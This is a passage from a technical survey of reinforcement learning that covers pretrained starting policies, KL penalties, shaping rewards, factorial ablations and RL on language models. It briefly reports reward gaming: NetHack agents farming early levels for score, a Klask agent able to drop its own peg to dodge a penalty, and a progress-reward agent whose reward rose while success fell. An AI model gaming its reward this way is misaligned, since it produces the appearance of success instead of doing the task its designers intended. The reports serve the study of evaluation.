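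Computing costs limited the experiment to one run per condition. The contrast between almost nothing and a diamond pickaxe is too large to be luck, but the gap between 13 and 25 would be more convincing with repeats. The starting policy was also not quite the only difference between conditions. The randomly initialised agent received a small bonus for keeping its actions random, while the pretrained agents had the KL penalty instead. The penalty's weight fell slightly after every round of training, reaching about 14% of its initial value after roughly 4,000 rounds, so the pretrained policy was still part of the objective at the end.

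A run with random weights and a KL penalty towards the cloned policy would have helped to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting weights. If that run had done well, some of the benefit could be attributed to the penalty.

### Skills that disappear before the agent needs them

The early-game agent without a KL penalty stalled after about 100,000 episodes and obtained only the four items it could already make before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop trees. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to be the reason, since they tried five and kept the best.

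Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied how this happens. The same weights produce the agent's behaviour in every state, so an update that improves its tree-chopping also changes what it would do at a furnace. An agent that regularly used furnaces would soon correct the damage. But early in training the agent doesn't reach the point of using one, and it may have lost the skill by the time it does.

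"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" distinguishes two situations that lead to forgetting. In a "state coverage gap", the pretrained agent knows the later part of a task but not the beginning. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the agent has learned the whole task by copying an expert, but its small errors add up and it rarely gets beyond the early part.

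Their robot-arm task has a state coverage gap. In one episode, the arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object round a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot both while learning the first two, and the run went no better than training from scratch. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had practised only from the seventh room onwards. Its success rate in that room fell during fine-tuning and began to recover when the agent reached the room again after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

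The dungeon game NetHack was an example of an imperfect cloning gap. The starting policy, a network trained to imitate 115 billion steps of play by the hand-written program AutoAscend, scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level of the dungeon, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score.

Forgetting can be reduced by penalising changes to the policy. Two of the methods that Wołczyk and colleagues tested add the same penalty,

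average over states s of KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s))

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the current one. This has the starting policy on the left, the opposite order to the KL penalty in the earlier section on theory, and the order matters for rare actions. Suppose the starting policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and training lowers the 0.3 to 0.003. The penalty is then 1.13 in this order and 0.34 in the other. If the probability goes on falling towards zero, the penalty in this order grows without limit, while in the other it never exceeds 0.36. Baker and colleagues also put the starting policy on the left, which makes it expensive to abandon an action completely.

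"Kickstarting" applies the penalty in states that the agent visits during fine-tuning. Behaviour-cloning replay instead applies it in stored states from pretraining, so the agent keeps rehearsing situations that it can't yet reach.

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where it raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. It failed completely on the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge. In both, the pretrained policy had never learned the beginning of the task, so the agent had nothing useful to copy there. Replay worked well on both, and with it the robot arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

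NetHack's score is an imperfect measure of progress. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. The gain from kickstarting doesn't seem to come only from this behaviour, because the agent also visited more levels and gathered more gold.

The Sokoban levels in NetHack show how a reward can affect which skills an agent keeps during fine-tuning. In these levels, the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders, which earns nothing immediately but later gives access to valuable equipment. During ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost this skill as it pursued quicker rewards. Replay preserved the skill, but kickstarting did so poorly because the agent met no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning.

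Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that holding an agent to a poor starting policy will stop it from improving, and that it may be hard to know in which states the old behaviour is worth keeping. Baker and colleagues found the same trade-off in Minecraft. A large penalty for departing from the starting policy kept the agent from optimising the reward properly, but with a small one it forgot its skills, so they began with a large penalty and reduced it.

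### Two clones with the same score

In preliminary Minecraft runs by Baker and colleagues, the agent that eventually earned more reward started from the weaker of two cloned policies. Before reinforcement learning, the early-game policy made only 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general policy. A third policy, trained further on recordings of people building houses, made 213 times as many and could also make stone tools. The house-building start earned more reward at first, but after about 800,000 episodes the early-game start overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron.

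*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a policy that imitates its demonstrator well can be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations include few examples of a situation, ordinary behaviour cloning may assign zero probability to an action the demonstrator would sometimes have taken there, and reinforcement learning may then never discover that action.

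Adding random noise everywhere would fix this, but it would also spoil the actions that the clone has learned well. Posterior behaviour cloning adds more variety where the recordings leave more doubt. For a table of states and actions, the two estimates of an action's probability are

ordinary cloning: n(s, a) / n(s)

posterior: (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

where n(s) is the number of times the state occurs in the recordings, n(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator took the action there, and A is the number of available actions. Suppose the door robot can go left, right or straight on, and its driver went left in all four recordings of one corner. Ordinary cloning gives going left a probability of 100%. The posterior gives it 5/7, or 71%, and leaves 14% for each of the others. After 400 recordings of the same choice, the posterior gives going left 99.5%.

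The method for real robots approximates this. Wagenmaker and colleagues train many networks on different random samples of the recordings and measure how much the networks' predictions differ in each state. They then add noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a single policy on the result.

The experiments tested the method on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. In the reinforcement learning stage, the robot tried each task many times and learned a Q-function from its successes and failures, while the policy stayed fixed. At each step of the final test, the policy proposed several actions and the robot took the one with the highest estimated Q-value. The table gives average success rates.

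| Starting policy | Before | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Equal noise in every state | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies scored almost the same before reinforcement learning, so the 27-point difference between ordinary and posterior cloning at the end must come from something the initial score doesn't measure. On a physical robot arm, posterior cloning raised the final number of successes from 5 to 13 out of 20 at putting a toy corn cob in a pot, and from 10 to 16 out of 20 at picking up a banana. However, there were few trials, and the posterior policy was already somewhat ahead before training.

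Wider variety could help by producing more informative practice or by giving the robot better actions to choose from. To separate these effects, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions in the final test. On a lifting task, the robot succeeded 68.1% of the time with ordinary cloning in both roles. Changing only the test policy to posterior cloning raised this to 82.7%, about the same as using posterior cloning for both. With posterior cloning for practice and ordinary cloning for the test, the success rate was only 29.4%. On this task, the benefit therefore came from having better actions to choose from in the final test, and they detected no benefit from better exploration.

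That result may not carry over to methods that change the policy's weights, where the practice data and the final policy are harder to separate. With a policy-gradient method on a more difficult assembly task, posterior cloning learned faster, reaching 75% success with about half as many samples.

The method widens the policy only where the recordings are sparse. If the driver consistently went left round the table in hundreds of recordings, the method would not help much with the door robot's habit of doing the same, because the recordings would leave little doubt about what the driver would do.

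### Knowing the body but not the task

A pretrained network can also carry over knowledge while having hardly any preference for particular actions. Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, pretrained networks for two four-legged robots and a humanoid. Like Baker and colleagues, they used an inverse dynamics model, but put it inside the agent instead of using it to label videos.

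Fan and colleagues first trained a model to predict which joint commands move a simulated robot's body from one position to another. To collect the training data, the robot moved about without a task, with a reward for reaching states where several copies of the model made different predictions and a few penalties for violent movements. They then placed the trained model's middle layers in both the policy network and the critic, with randomly initialised layers before and after them. The new output layers kept the initial actions close to zero on average, as in an ordinary untrained network. The policy therefore started with some information about the robot's body but no tendency to walk.

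Across nine tasks, with five runs of each, the pretrained network needed 36.2% fewer training rounds to reach 90% of the final performance of the same network with random weights. Its final performance was 4.3% higher on average. The effects varied by task. Pretraining cut the number of rounds by 41.8% when a four-legged robot had to climb down obstacles, but did not change the final result. When the same robot had to follow commanded speeds, pretraining cut the rounds by 33.1% and raised the final reward by 10.1%.

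Fan and colleagues' design has about four times as many parameters as the networks normally used for these tasks, and with random weights it learned more slowly than the normal networks. Comparing the pretrained design only with a normal network would have mixed the effect of its weights with the effect of its size. On a jumping task, the normal network still learned faster than the pretrained one and reached better final performance.

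Pretraining can also worsen results without passing on unwanted behaviour. On two climbing tasks, pretraining on 7,000 or 70,000 samples gave worse results than starting from random weights, whereas pretraining on 7 million samples gave better ones. Fan and colleagues think the networks overfitted the smaller datasets, so their features were of little use for new movements. They measured reward and terrain difficulty, which would not show whether pretraining changed the robots' final gait.

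### OpenAI Five and a second run from scratch

Pretraining mostly helped in the examples so far, but an inherited policy can also leave an agent worse off than a fresh start. The clearest hint of this comes from OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training, and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

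Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe training one agent while the game's publisher released new versions and the team enlarged the network and gave the agent new information and actions. After each of more than twenty such changes, they transferred the old weights to the new network so that it played as well as before, and then continued training. They call this "surgery", and it meant that training on each new problem began with a policy from an earlier one.

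OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, restarting training after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. But they conclude that the agent with inherited weights levelled off below the agent trained from scratch.

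This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting policy, because Rerun also had the final game, network and program throughout, and a simpler training schedule based on what the team had learned. Still, Berner and colleagues describe one way previously learned behaviour could hold an agent back. When they gave the agent a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations in which the action would have helped. A fairer comparison would train one agent from an inherited policy and another from a random one, both in the final version of the game, with the same schedule and amount of further training.

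Both agents had a shaped reward. Winning earned each hero 5. Destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and dying subtracted 1. Heroes also earned 0.006 for each unit of gold, and different amounts for experience, health and other signs of progress. To keep the game competitive, the program subtracted the opposing team's average reward. It also scaled down every reward except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because stronger heroes late in the game would otherwise earn far more than weak ones at the start.

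Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they point out that the guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that the agent keeps the reward for gaining gold after it spends or loses the gold.

Early in Rerun's training, the shaping rewards outweighed the reward for winning because the discount factor corresponded to a horizon of 180 seconds. At the start of a 20-minute game, the eventual win was worth 5 × e^(−1200/180), or about 0.006, the same as one unit of gold gained immediately. With OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds, the same win was worth 1.2, or 200 units of gold.

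In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent only for winning or losing, and lengthened the horizon to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program scored about 100, and a player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly 80% of games. The agent played the opening less effectively than the one trained with the shaped reward, but learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

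An agent with a random starting policy learned Dota 2 fairly well from a sparse reward, but one in Minecraft earned almost nothing even with a shaped reward. Self-play probably explains much of this difference. When two copies of a weak agent play each other, one of them still wins, so the agent has something to learn from even at the beginning. The Minecraft agent had no such opponent, and a policy that can't collect a log gets almost no reward, even if many later items are also rewarded.

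### Human habits, lost and found again

The Go program AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, a move that professionals at first took for an operator's mistake. Players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, so starting from human play evidently didn't confine AlphaGo to what humans would do.

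Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver, one of its developers, says that over 40 days of training the program gradually discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. He says it later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that no human player knew and that professionals now study.

Comparing the two programs doesn't show how much stronger or weaker human data made the final player, because the training method changed along with the starting policy. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero replaced imitation with a search through possible moves during training. But Silver's account shows that human-like behaviour can appear without a human starting policy. Someone who examined AlphaGo Zero only in the middle of its training might well have concluded that it had copied the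 corner sequences from humans.

Human data is even harder to isolate in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, because it entered the training in several ways. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and during reinforcement learning it also received statistics from human games to guide choices such as the order of its buildings. Human data also entered the objective through a KL penalty, which Baker and colleagues cite as the precedent for the one they used in Minecraft. Removing the human games would therefore remove the starting policy, the guidance and part of the objective at once.

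How well the imitation stage uses the games also matters. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), the best agent trained only on recorded human games won 90% of its matches against AlphaStar's earlier cloned policy. Comparing a random start with one cloned policy can therefore underestimate how much human data can help.

The robot-arm experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues shows the opposite of AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery, because the robot-arm agent started with a skill, lost it and relearned it in a different form. They recorded the original policy pushing an object round a wall, and measured during fine-tuning how much probability the agent gave to the recorded actions. After 100,000 steps, the agent still gave some of them a high probability, but it no longer succeeded at all. After 500,000 steps, it gave all of them a low probability. It later relearned the task, but the probabilities never returned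 to their original level, so it had found another way of pushing the object.

Fine-tuning had erased the starting policy's original method of pushing the object before the agent needed it, so knowing the starting policy would not have been enough to predict how the trained agent pushed the object.

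## Experiments that change both, and how to divide the credit

A cloned starting policy and a shaping reward often solve the same problem: an agent starting from scratch rarely reaches a sparse reward. An agent that has one of them may therefore gain little from the other. Suppose the door robot succeeds in 2% of episodes with neither aid, 90% with a cloned start, 91% with a well-designed progress reward and 92% with both. Removing the cloned start from the full system lowers success by 1 point, and removing the progress reward instead lowers it by 2. Together the two aids raised success by 90 points, but a designer who only removed them one at a time might conclude that neither matters much.

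An ablation removes or replaces a component to see what it contributed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common designs. Leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full system, and add-one-in starts from a baseline and adds the components in turn. The paper warns that even a clean ablation doesn't show that components are independent. For the door robot, an add-one-in ablation would credit cloning with 88 points if the designer added it first and 1 point if they added it last.

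*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) used leave-one-out ablation on a program for Indian Rummy, a card game in which a player must arrange all 13 cards into valid groups to win. The program's starting policy was cloned from 10,000 games that a search program had played against itself, and its shaping reward tracked the point value of the cards not yet in a group. After training, it won 53.9% of games against the same search program, compared with 52.2% when trained without shaping and 52.4% without cloning. The version without cloning was up to 15 percentage points behind early in training but caught up about 70% of the way through, so Mohan concludes that cloning isn't strictly necessary for the final result.

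That conclusion holds only for agents that have the shaping reward. Mohan explains that the agent started slowly because random play almost never completes a valid hand, so it had to learn from the shaping reward before it could win. None of the ablations removed both aids. An agent with neither might have learned very little, and a random player wins only 0.3% of games against this opponent. Each ablation also used a single seed, so differences of 1 or 2 points may be chance.

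This kind of overlap also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends a pretrained model for a given task, uses each model's name and description as inputs. Each input contributed a lot by itself, but leave-one-out ablation obscured this because either could largely replace the other.

### All four combinations in a table-top game

A factorial experiment avoids the problem by running every combination of reward and starting policy. *KlaskTron-IL* does this for Klask, a game in which two players use magnets under a board to move pegs and knock a ball into each other's goal. A player's peg can also fall into its own goal, which ends the episode. The agents started from a random or a cloned policy and trained with PPO on a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward was 10 for scoring and −10 for conceding. The dense reward added terms for moving the ball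 towards the opponent's goal, touching it and hitting it fast, among others.

Each combination had five training runs with different seeds, and each trained agent played 1,000 episodes against a fixed expert program. The table gives the share of episodes that ended with the agent's peg in its own goal.

| Starting policy | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 5.1% |
| Cloned | 13% | 6.7% |

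Cloning cut the rate by 21 points under the sparse reward and raised it by 1.6 points under the dense one. The difference between these effects, 22.6 points, is the interaction. It would be zero if cloning changed the rate by the same amount under both rewards.

Together, the two aids cut the rate by 27.3 points, but leave-one-out ablation would have missed most of that effect. Removing cloning from the full system lowers the rate from 6.7% to 5.1%, so cloning looks slightly harmful. Removing the dense reward instead raises it to 13%, so shaping looks worth 6.3 points.

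### Averaging over the order

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, divide credit among the settings of a learning program with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which a designer could add the components. With two aids there are only two orders. For the Klask agents, the fall in own-goal endings divides as follows, in percentage points:

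| Order | Credit to cloning | Credit to shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning first | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Shaping first | −1.6 | 28.9 |
| Average | 9.7 | 17.6 |

Every row adds up to 27.3 points. Each aid's average equals what it achieves alone (21 or 28.9 points) minus 11.3 points, which is half the interaction, so the method splits the overlap equally.

The equal split is a convention. When either aid alone would have prevented the own goals, no experiment can show which one did. The average also doesn't describe what happened to any particular agent. For a designer deciding whether to add cloning to a dense reward, the relevant figure is −1.6, while for one who has only a sparse reward, it is 21.

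Averaging is more useful when there are many factors, but each one doubles the number of combinations. A KL penalty towards the cloned policy would be a natural third factor in Klask, since in the Minecraft experiment only the pretrained agents had one. Adding it would mean eight combinations, or 40 runs with five seeds each. Wever and colleagues found that interactions among small groups of settings explained most of the improvement in their benchmarks, so researchers with many factors may not always need to run every combination.

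### How firm the Klask numbers are

The 21-point effect of cloning under the sparse reward comes largely from two of the five agents with random starts, which collapsed and ended 56.4% and 48.5% of their episodes with an own goal. The other three averaged about 22%, ranging from 17.6% to 29.0%. No agent with a cloned start exceeded 24.0%. Cloning may therefore mainly prevent an occasional collapse, with a smaller benefit in ordinary runs.

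Because the runs varied widely, only one difference between cloned and random starts was clear at the 95% level. Under the sparse reward, episodes lasted 38.4 steps longer with a cloned start (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 74.5). The interval for the difference in own-goal endings included zero, so the division into 9.7 and 17.6 points is very uncertain.

An early comparison with one seed suggested that cloning made agents worse under the dense reward. This effect disappeared when the researchers trained agents with more seeds and tested them against the expert program instead of a cloned opponent.

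The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Agents with a random start and a dense reward scored own goals in only 5.1% of episodes, so cloning could have lowered their rate by at most 5.1 points. If cloning had cut their rate by the same proportion as under the sparse reward, the rate would have fallen to about 2%, and the interaction would still have been about 18 points. Much of the 22.6-point interaction therefore arises because agents with the dense reward scored few own goals even without cloning.

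The dense reward also included a separate penalty of 10 when the agent's peg fell into its own goal, and the sparse reward did not. Under the sparse reward, this ended the episode without a penalty, while conceding in the ordinary way carried a penalty of 10. An agent that expected to concede more often than it scored could get a higher reward by dropping its own peg in. The 17.6 points credited to shaping therefore combine the effects of guidance towards good play and of a direct penalty for the outcome in the table. Adding the same penalty to the sparse reward would separate the two effects.

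### Comparisons with a missing or mismatched cell

*Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019) reported a similar pattern in a simulated lunar lander. Under a sparse reward, a standard algorithm without demonstrations made effectively no progress, while two methods that pretrained on demonstrations did about as well as they had under a dense reward. However, those two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the starting policy wasn't the only difference. The experiment also used only three seeds.

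*TRACE* (2026), which trains language models to identify the causes of an effect, tests three of the four combinations of supervised training and reward. A model that began with supervised training gave fully correct answers 59.6% of the time under a reward for partly correct answers, and 75.7% with an added reward for complete ones. With both rewards but no supervised training, the model reached 43.4%. If the missing combination, the original reward without supervised training, had scored 27.3%, the two effects would add up. A lower score would mean that they overlap, and a higher one that each makes the other more useful.

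### Which part of a pretrained start still helps

A pretrained network can help an agent try useful actions or interpret its observations. A dense reward might replace the first benefit but not the second. The experiments in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* fit this idea. The pretraining method, ROVER, uses no task reward and trains an agent to spread its time over as many different places as possible.

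In one test, the agent received its position as a simple code, so pretraining could help only through the policy. The reward was −1 per step until the agent reached a goal, so it did not indicate the goal's direction. An agent without pretraining learned much more slowly when the goal was in a more distant room, while distance made little difference to the pretrained agent. When a dense reward for closeness to the goal was used instead, the pretrained policy gave no significant advantage. Pretrained perception still sped up learning from images.

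This makes sense, because a distance reward indicates whether the agent is getting closer but not how to find walls and openings in an image. The researchers could test this by comparing agents that start with a random network, only the pretrained image encoder, or both the pretrained encoder and policy, and training each kind under both a sparse and a dense reward.

Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026), in *ZERITH V2.5*, located the benefit of pretraining by changing the starting weights of two parts of a robot system. One part, the video model, predicts future video. The other, the action policy, uses the video model's internal features to choose movements. Their layers have the same structure, so weights from the video model also fit the policy. Han and colleagues adapted the video model to footage of the robot's tasks over 3,000 training updates. They then started one part, the other, both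 or neither from the adapted weights, and trained the whole system. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions.

| Where training began from adapted weights | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 37.5% |
| Video model only | 57.2% |
| Action policy only | 33.6% |
| Both parts | 56.7% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the video model. Averaged over both orders of changing the two components, the video model contributed 21.4 points and the action policy −2.2. These were single runs, and the system with no adapted weights averaged 39.9% over three seeds, so the loss from changing only the policy may be chance. A gain of nearly 20 points is much harder to explain by chance.

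The version with only the policy adapted began joint training with slightly lower action error than the version with no adapted weights, but ended with the lowest success rate. Han and colleagues trained on demonstrations rather than rewards, so their experiment doesn't show how pretraining interacts with shaping. The same swap in a reinforcement learning experiment would show whether a shaping reward replaces what the policy has learned, what the perception layers have learned, or both.

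### Enough runs to see an interaction

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five seeds per combination, the standard error is 6.3 points for the difference between two combinations and 8.9 for the interaction. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% level, the usual calculation gives about 17 seeds per combination for a difference and about 32 per combination for an interaction.

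Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how the number of seeds affects the risk of statistical errors. They also warn that common tests can give the wrong estimate of this risk when results don't meet the tests' assumptions. Runs that either collapse or do well, as in Klask, are an obvious case. If 40% of runs collapse, a researcher who trains three has a 22% chance of seeing no collapse, and one who trains five has an 8% chance. Publishing every run's result alongside the average lets readers see such a split.

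Even a large difference measured across several tasks can be uncertain. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) tested variants of a shaping method on ten games, with one seed per game. Replacing the method's usual source of guidance with a cloned policy lowered scores by a median of 22.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11).

The seeds also have to cover the whole training procedure, including pre-initialisation. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained language-model agents three times with each of two reinforcement learning methods. On familiar kinds of task, one method averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the other 47.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0. Every run began from the same pretrained model, so, as the paper notes, these small standard deviations measure only the variation from reinforcement learning. A claim about cloning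 in general needs several cloned policies, each trained separately, because one may happen to be a better starting point than another.

### Tuning each combination and counting all the training

Settings that work well with one reward may work poorly with another. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained a lunar lander with PPO and paired settings such as the learning rate and discount factor with the weights of reward terms for tilt, distance and speed. For each pair they tried a grid of 100 by 100 values with ten seeds per point, and found that the best value of one often depended on the other. Tuning settings and reward weights together gave significantly better results than the baseline in two of their four environments and competitive results in the other two.

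If a designer tunes the learning rate for a cloned start with a dense reward and then uses it for every combination of start and reward, the comparison favours the combination it was tuned for. A cloned policy may need a low learning rate to avoid losing its skills, while a random one may learn too slowly at the same rate. Each combination should therefore get its own search, with the same amount of computation. One PPO search by Dierkes and colleagues used as much computation as 133 full training runs, so searches for four combinations would take the equivalent of 532 runs before the final test. They retrained each chosen configuration with ten new seeds, which prevents a lucky run during tuning from counting as evidence.

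The training budget should include pretraining. In a comparison by Han and colleagues, the adapted system used 3,000 updates before it began learning actions. After 5,000 total updates, it succeeded in 4.2% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 21.3% for a system that had learned actions from the start. If we count only action training, the adapted system leads by 31.1% to 21.3% after 5,000 updates. By 30,000 total updates, it had a large lead under either way of counting, and the other system had reached only 38.5% after 50,000. Results at several total budgets show how much training the pretrained system needs before it overtakes the other.

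How much pretraining to count towards each task also depends on how often the designer will reuse it. ROVER needed about 7,800 steps of practice in a five-room environment with 109 possible goal positions. Its researchers divide this by the number of goals to get 72 steps per task. That is reasonable for someone who will train an agent for every goal, but a designer with a single goal has to count all 7,800. The same applies to shaping when the designer has to train a network to supply the potential or uses trial runs to revise the reward.

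### Scoring the task and watching the behaviour

We can't fairly compare agents that learned under different rewards by looking at their training rewards. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) includes an ablation in which the agent was rewarded directly for estimated progress, rather than using that estimate as a potential. The success rate improved early and then fell, while the episode reward kept rising. Dierkes and colleagues scored every policy on an objective the agent never received in training, such as how quickly the lander landed or how much dirt a robot arm wiped from a table.

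Win rates are worth measuring even when the shaping is supposed to be harmless, because they don't include the shaping reward. Mohan describes the rummy program's shaping as preserving the best policy, but the formula leaves out the discount factor and the final potential isn't always zero, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

A single task score may still miss the effect of an aid. In Klask, all four combinations scored between 0.123 and 0.138 goals per episode, but they differed greatly in how often episodes ended in own goals. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot learned with human help to put a peg in a hole. Changing how its policy was initialised left final success at 100% but doubled the learning time from 8 to 16 minutes.

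An average can also hide a loss in one kind of situation. The supervised model in *TRACE* scored 63.7% before reinforcement learning and 75.7% after training with both reward terms. But in cases where there was no signal to find, its accuracy fell from 76% to 49%, and adding a KL penalty lowered it further, to 30%. The loss is visible because *TRACE* reports each kind of case separately.

Agents can also earn similar scores while acting differently, as two policies for the memory system in *EASE-KV* did. Their actions raise or lower the attention a language model gives to each stored memory. An action of 0 leaves a memory's attention unchanged, while −4 multiplies its weight relative to the rest of the prompt by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The policy that initially preferred 0 left most memories unchanged and strengthened a few, while the policy trained from scratch strongly suppressed most of them.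 Both approaches can give a few memories more attention than the rest, which may be why the policies' accuracies were only 2 points apart.

The two policies could behave quite differently if most of the stored memories were relevant, because one would suppress nearly all of them. *EASE-KV* presents its comparison as descriptive, and its records don't show that all other training settings were identical. An experiment on starting policies should record the actions as well as the score, and include test cases where the policies' different tendencies would lead to different results.

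### Training on after the aids have gone

A trained policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so switching off the shaping reward during evaluation changes the score but not the behaviour. To find out whether the behaviour depends on the shaping, the designer has to continue training on the task reward alone. A copy of the agent trained for the same number of extra steps with the shaping still on shows how much the behaviour would have changed anyway. The critic has learned to predict returns that include the shaping reward and needs time to adjust, so a brief drop in performance just after the change may be only weak evidence that the behaviour depends on the shaping.

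Annealing removes the shaping during the original run, but the designer still needs a comparison with constant shaping to see what the removal did. If a KL penalty also makes the starting policy part of the objective, the designer should remove that penalty in a separate test, because removing the shaping and the penalty together would leave the same uncertainty about credit as adding them together.

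In Klask, all four groups could continue training under the sparse reward. If the difference between cloned and random starts became the same for both initial rewards, the original interaction would have been temporary. If the difference still depended on the initial reward, that reward would have had a lasting effect on the policy. Own-goal endings might also rise again among the agents trained with the dense reward, since the sparse reward doesn't penalise own goals. That would suggest these agents had avoided their own goal because of the penalty, not because avoiding it helped them win.

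## Experiments on language models

A language model is the extreme case of pre-initialisation. Each of its actions adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, chosen from a vocabulary of thousands. A policy that picked at random among 10,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁴⁰ attempts on average. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of training a language model from scratch by reinforcement learning to this large number of possible actions. Developers instead start from a model that has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, which may solve many of the training problems before it receives any reward.

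For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets the same score. The pass-or-fail reward is as sparse as the door robot's, and it is useful only because the starting model already succeeds some of the time.

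### Habits present before training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared different starting models trained with the same reward and algorithm. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

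Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting a subgoal and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its score rose as it checked results and abandoned failing approaches more often. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested whether the habits explained the difference in performance. They fine-tuned Llama on a small set of puzzle solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

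Solutions that showed the habits but reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. Llama stayed at 30–35% when the examples contained no reasoning or only meaningless filler of the same length. The benefit therefore came from the habits rather than from the correctness or length of the examples.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried a less specialised treatment, in which they further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. Text rich in the four habits let Llama match Qwen. The same amount of text in the same format, but with few signs of the habits, produced only limited improvement.

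Which habits survived training depended on both the reward and the combination of habits in the starting model. When Llama started with all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. When it started with backtracking and only one of those other two, that one persisted. The same reward thus produced different ways of solving the same puzzles. These results come from one type of puzzle and two small models, and other tasks may favour other habits.

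### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model in every run but made the reward progressively worse. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the gain after 300 steps of GRPO with each reward.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
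| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In the experiment that rewarded wrong answers, those answers were ones the starting model often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so rewarding them may still have encouraged mostly sound reasoning. This explanation does not apply to random rewards, which do not depend on the model's answer.

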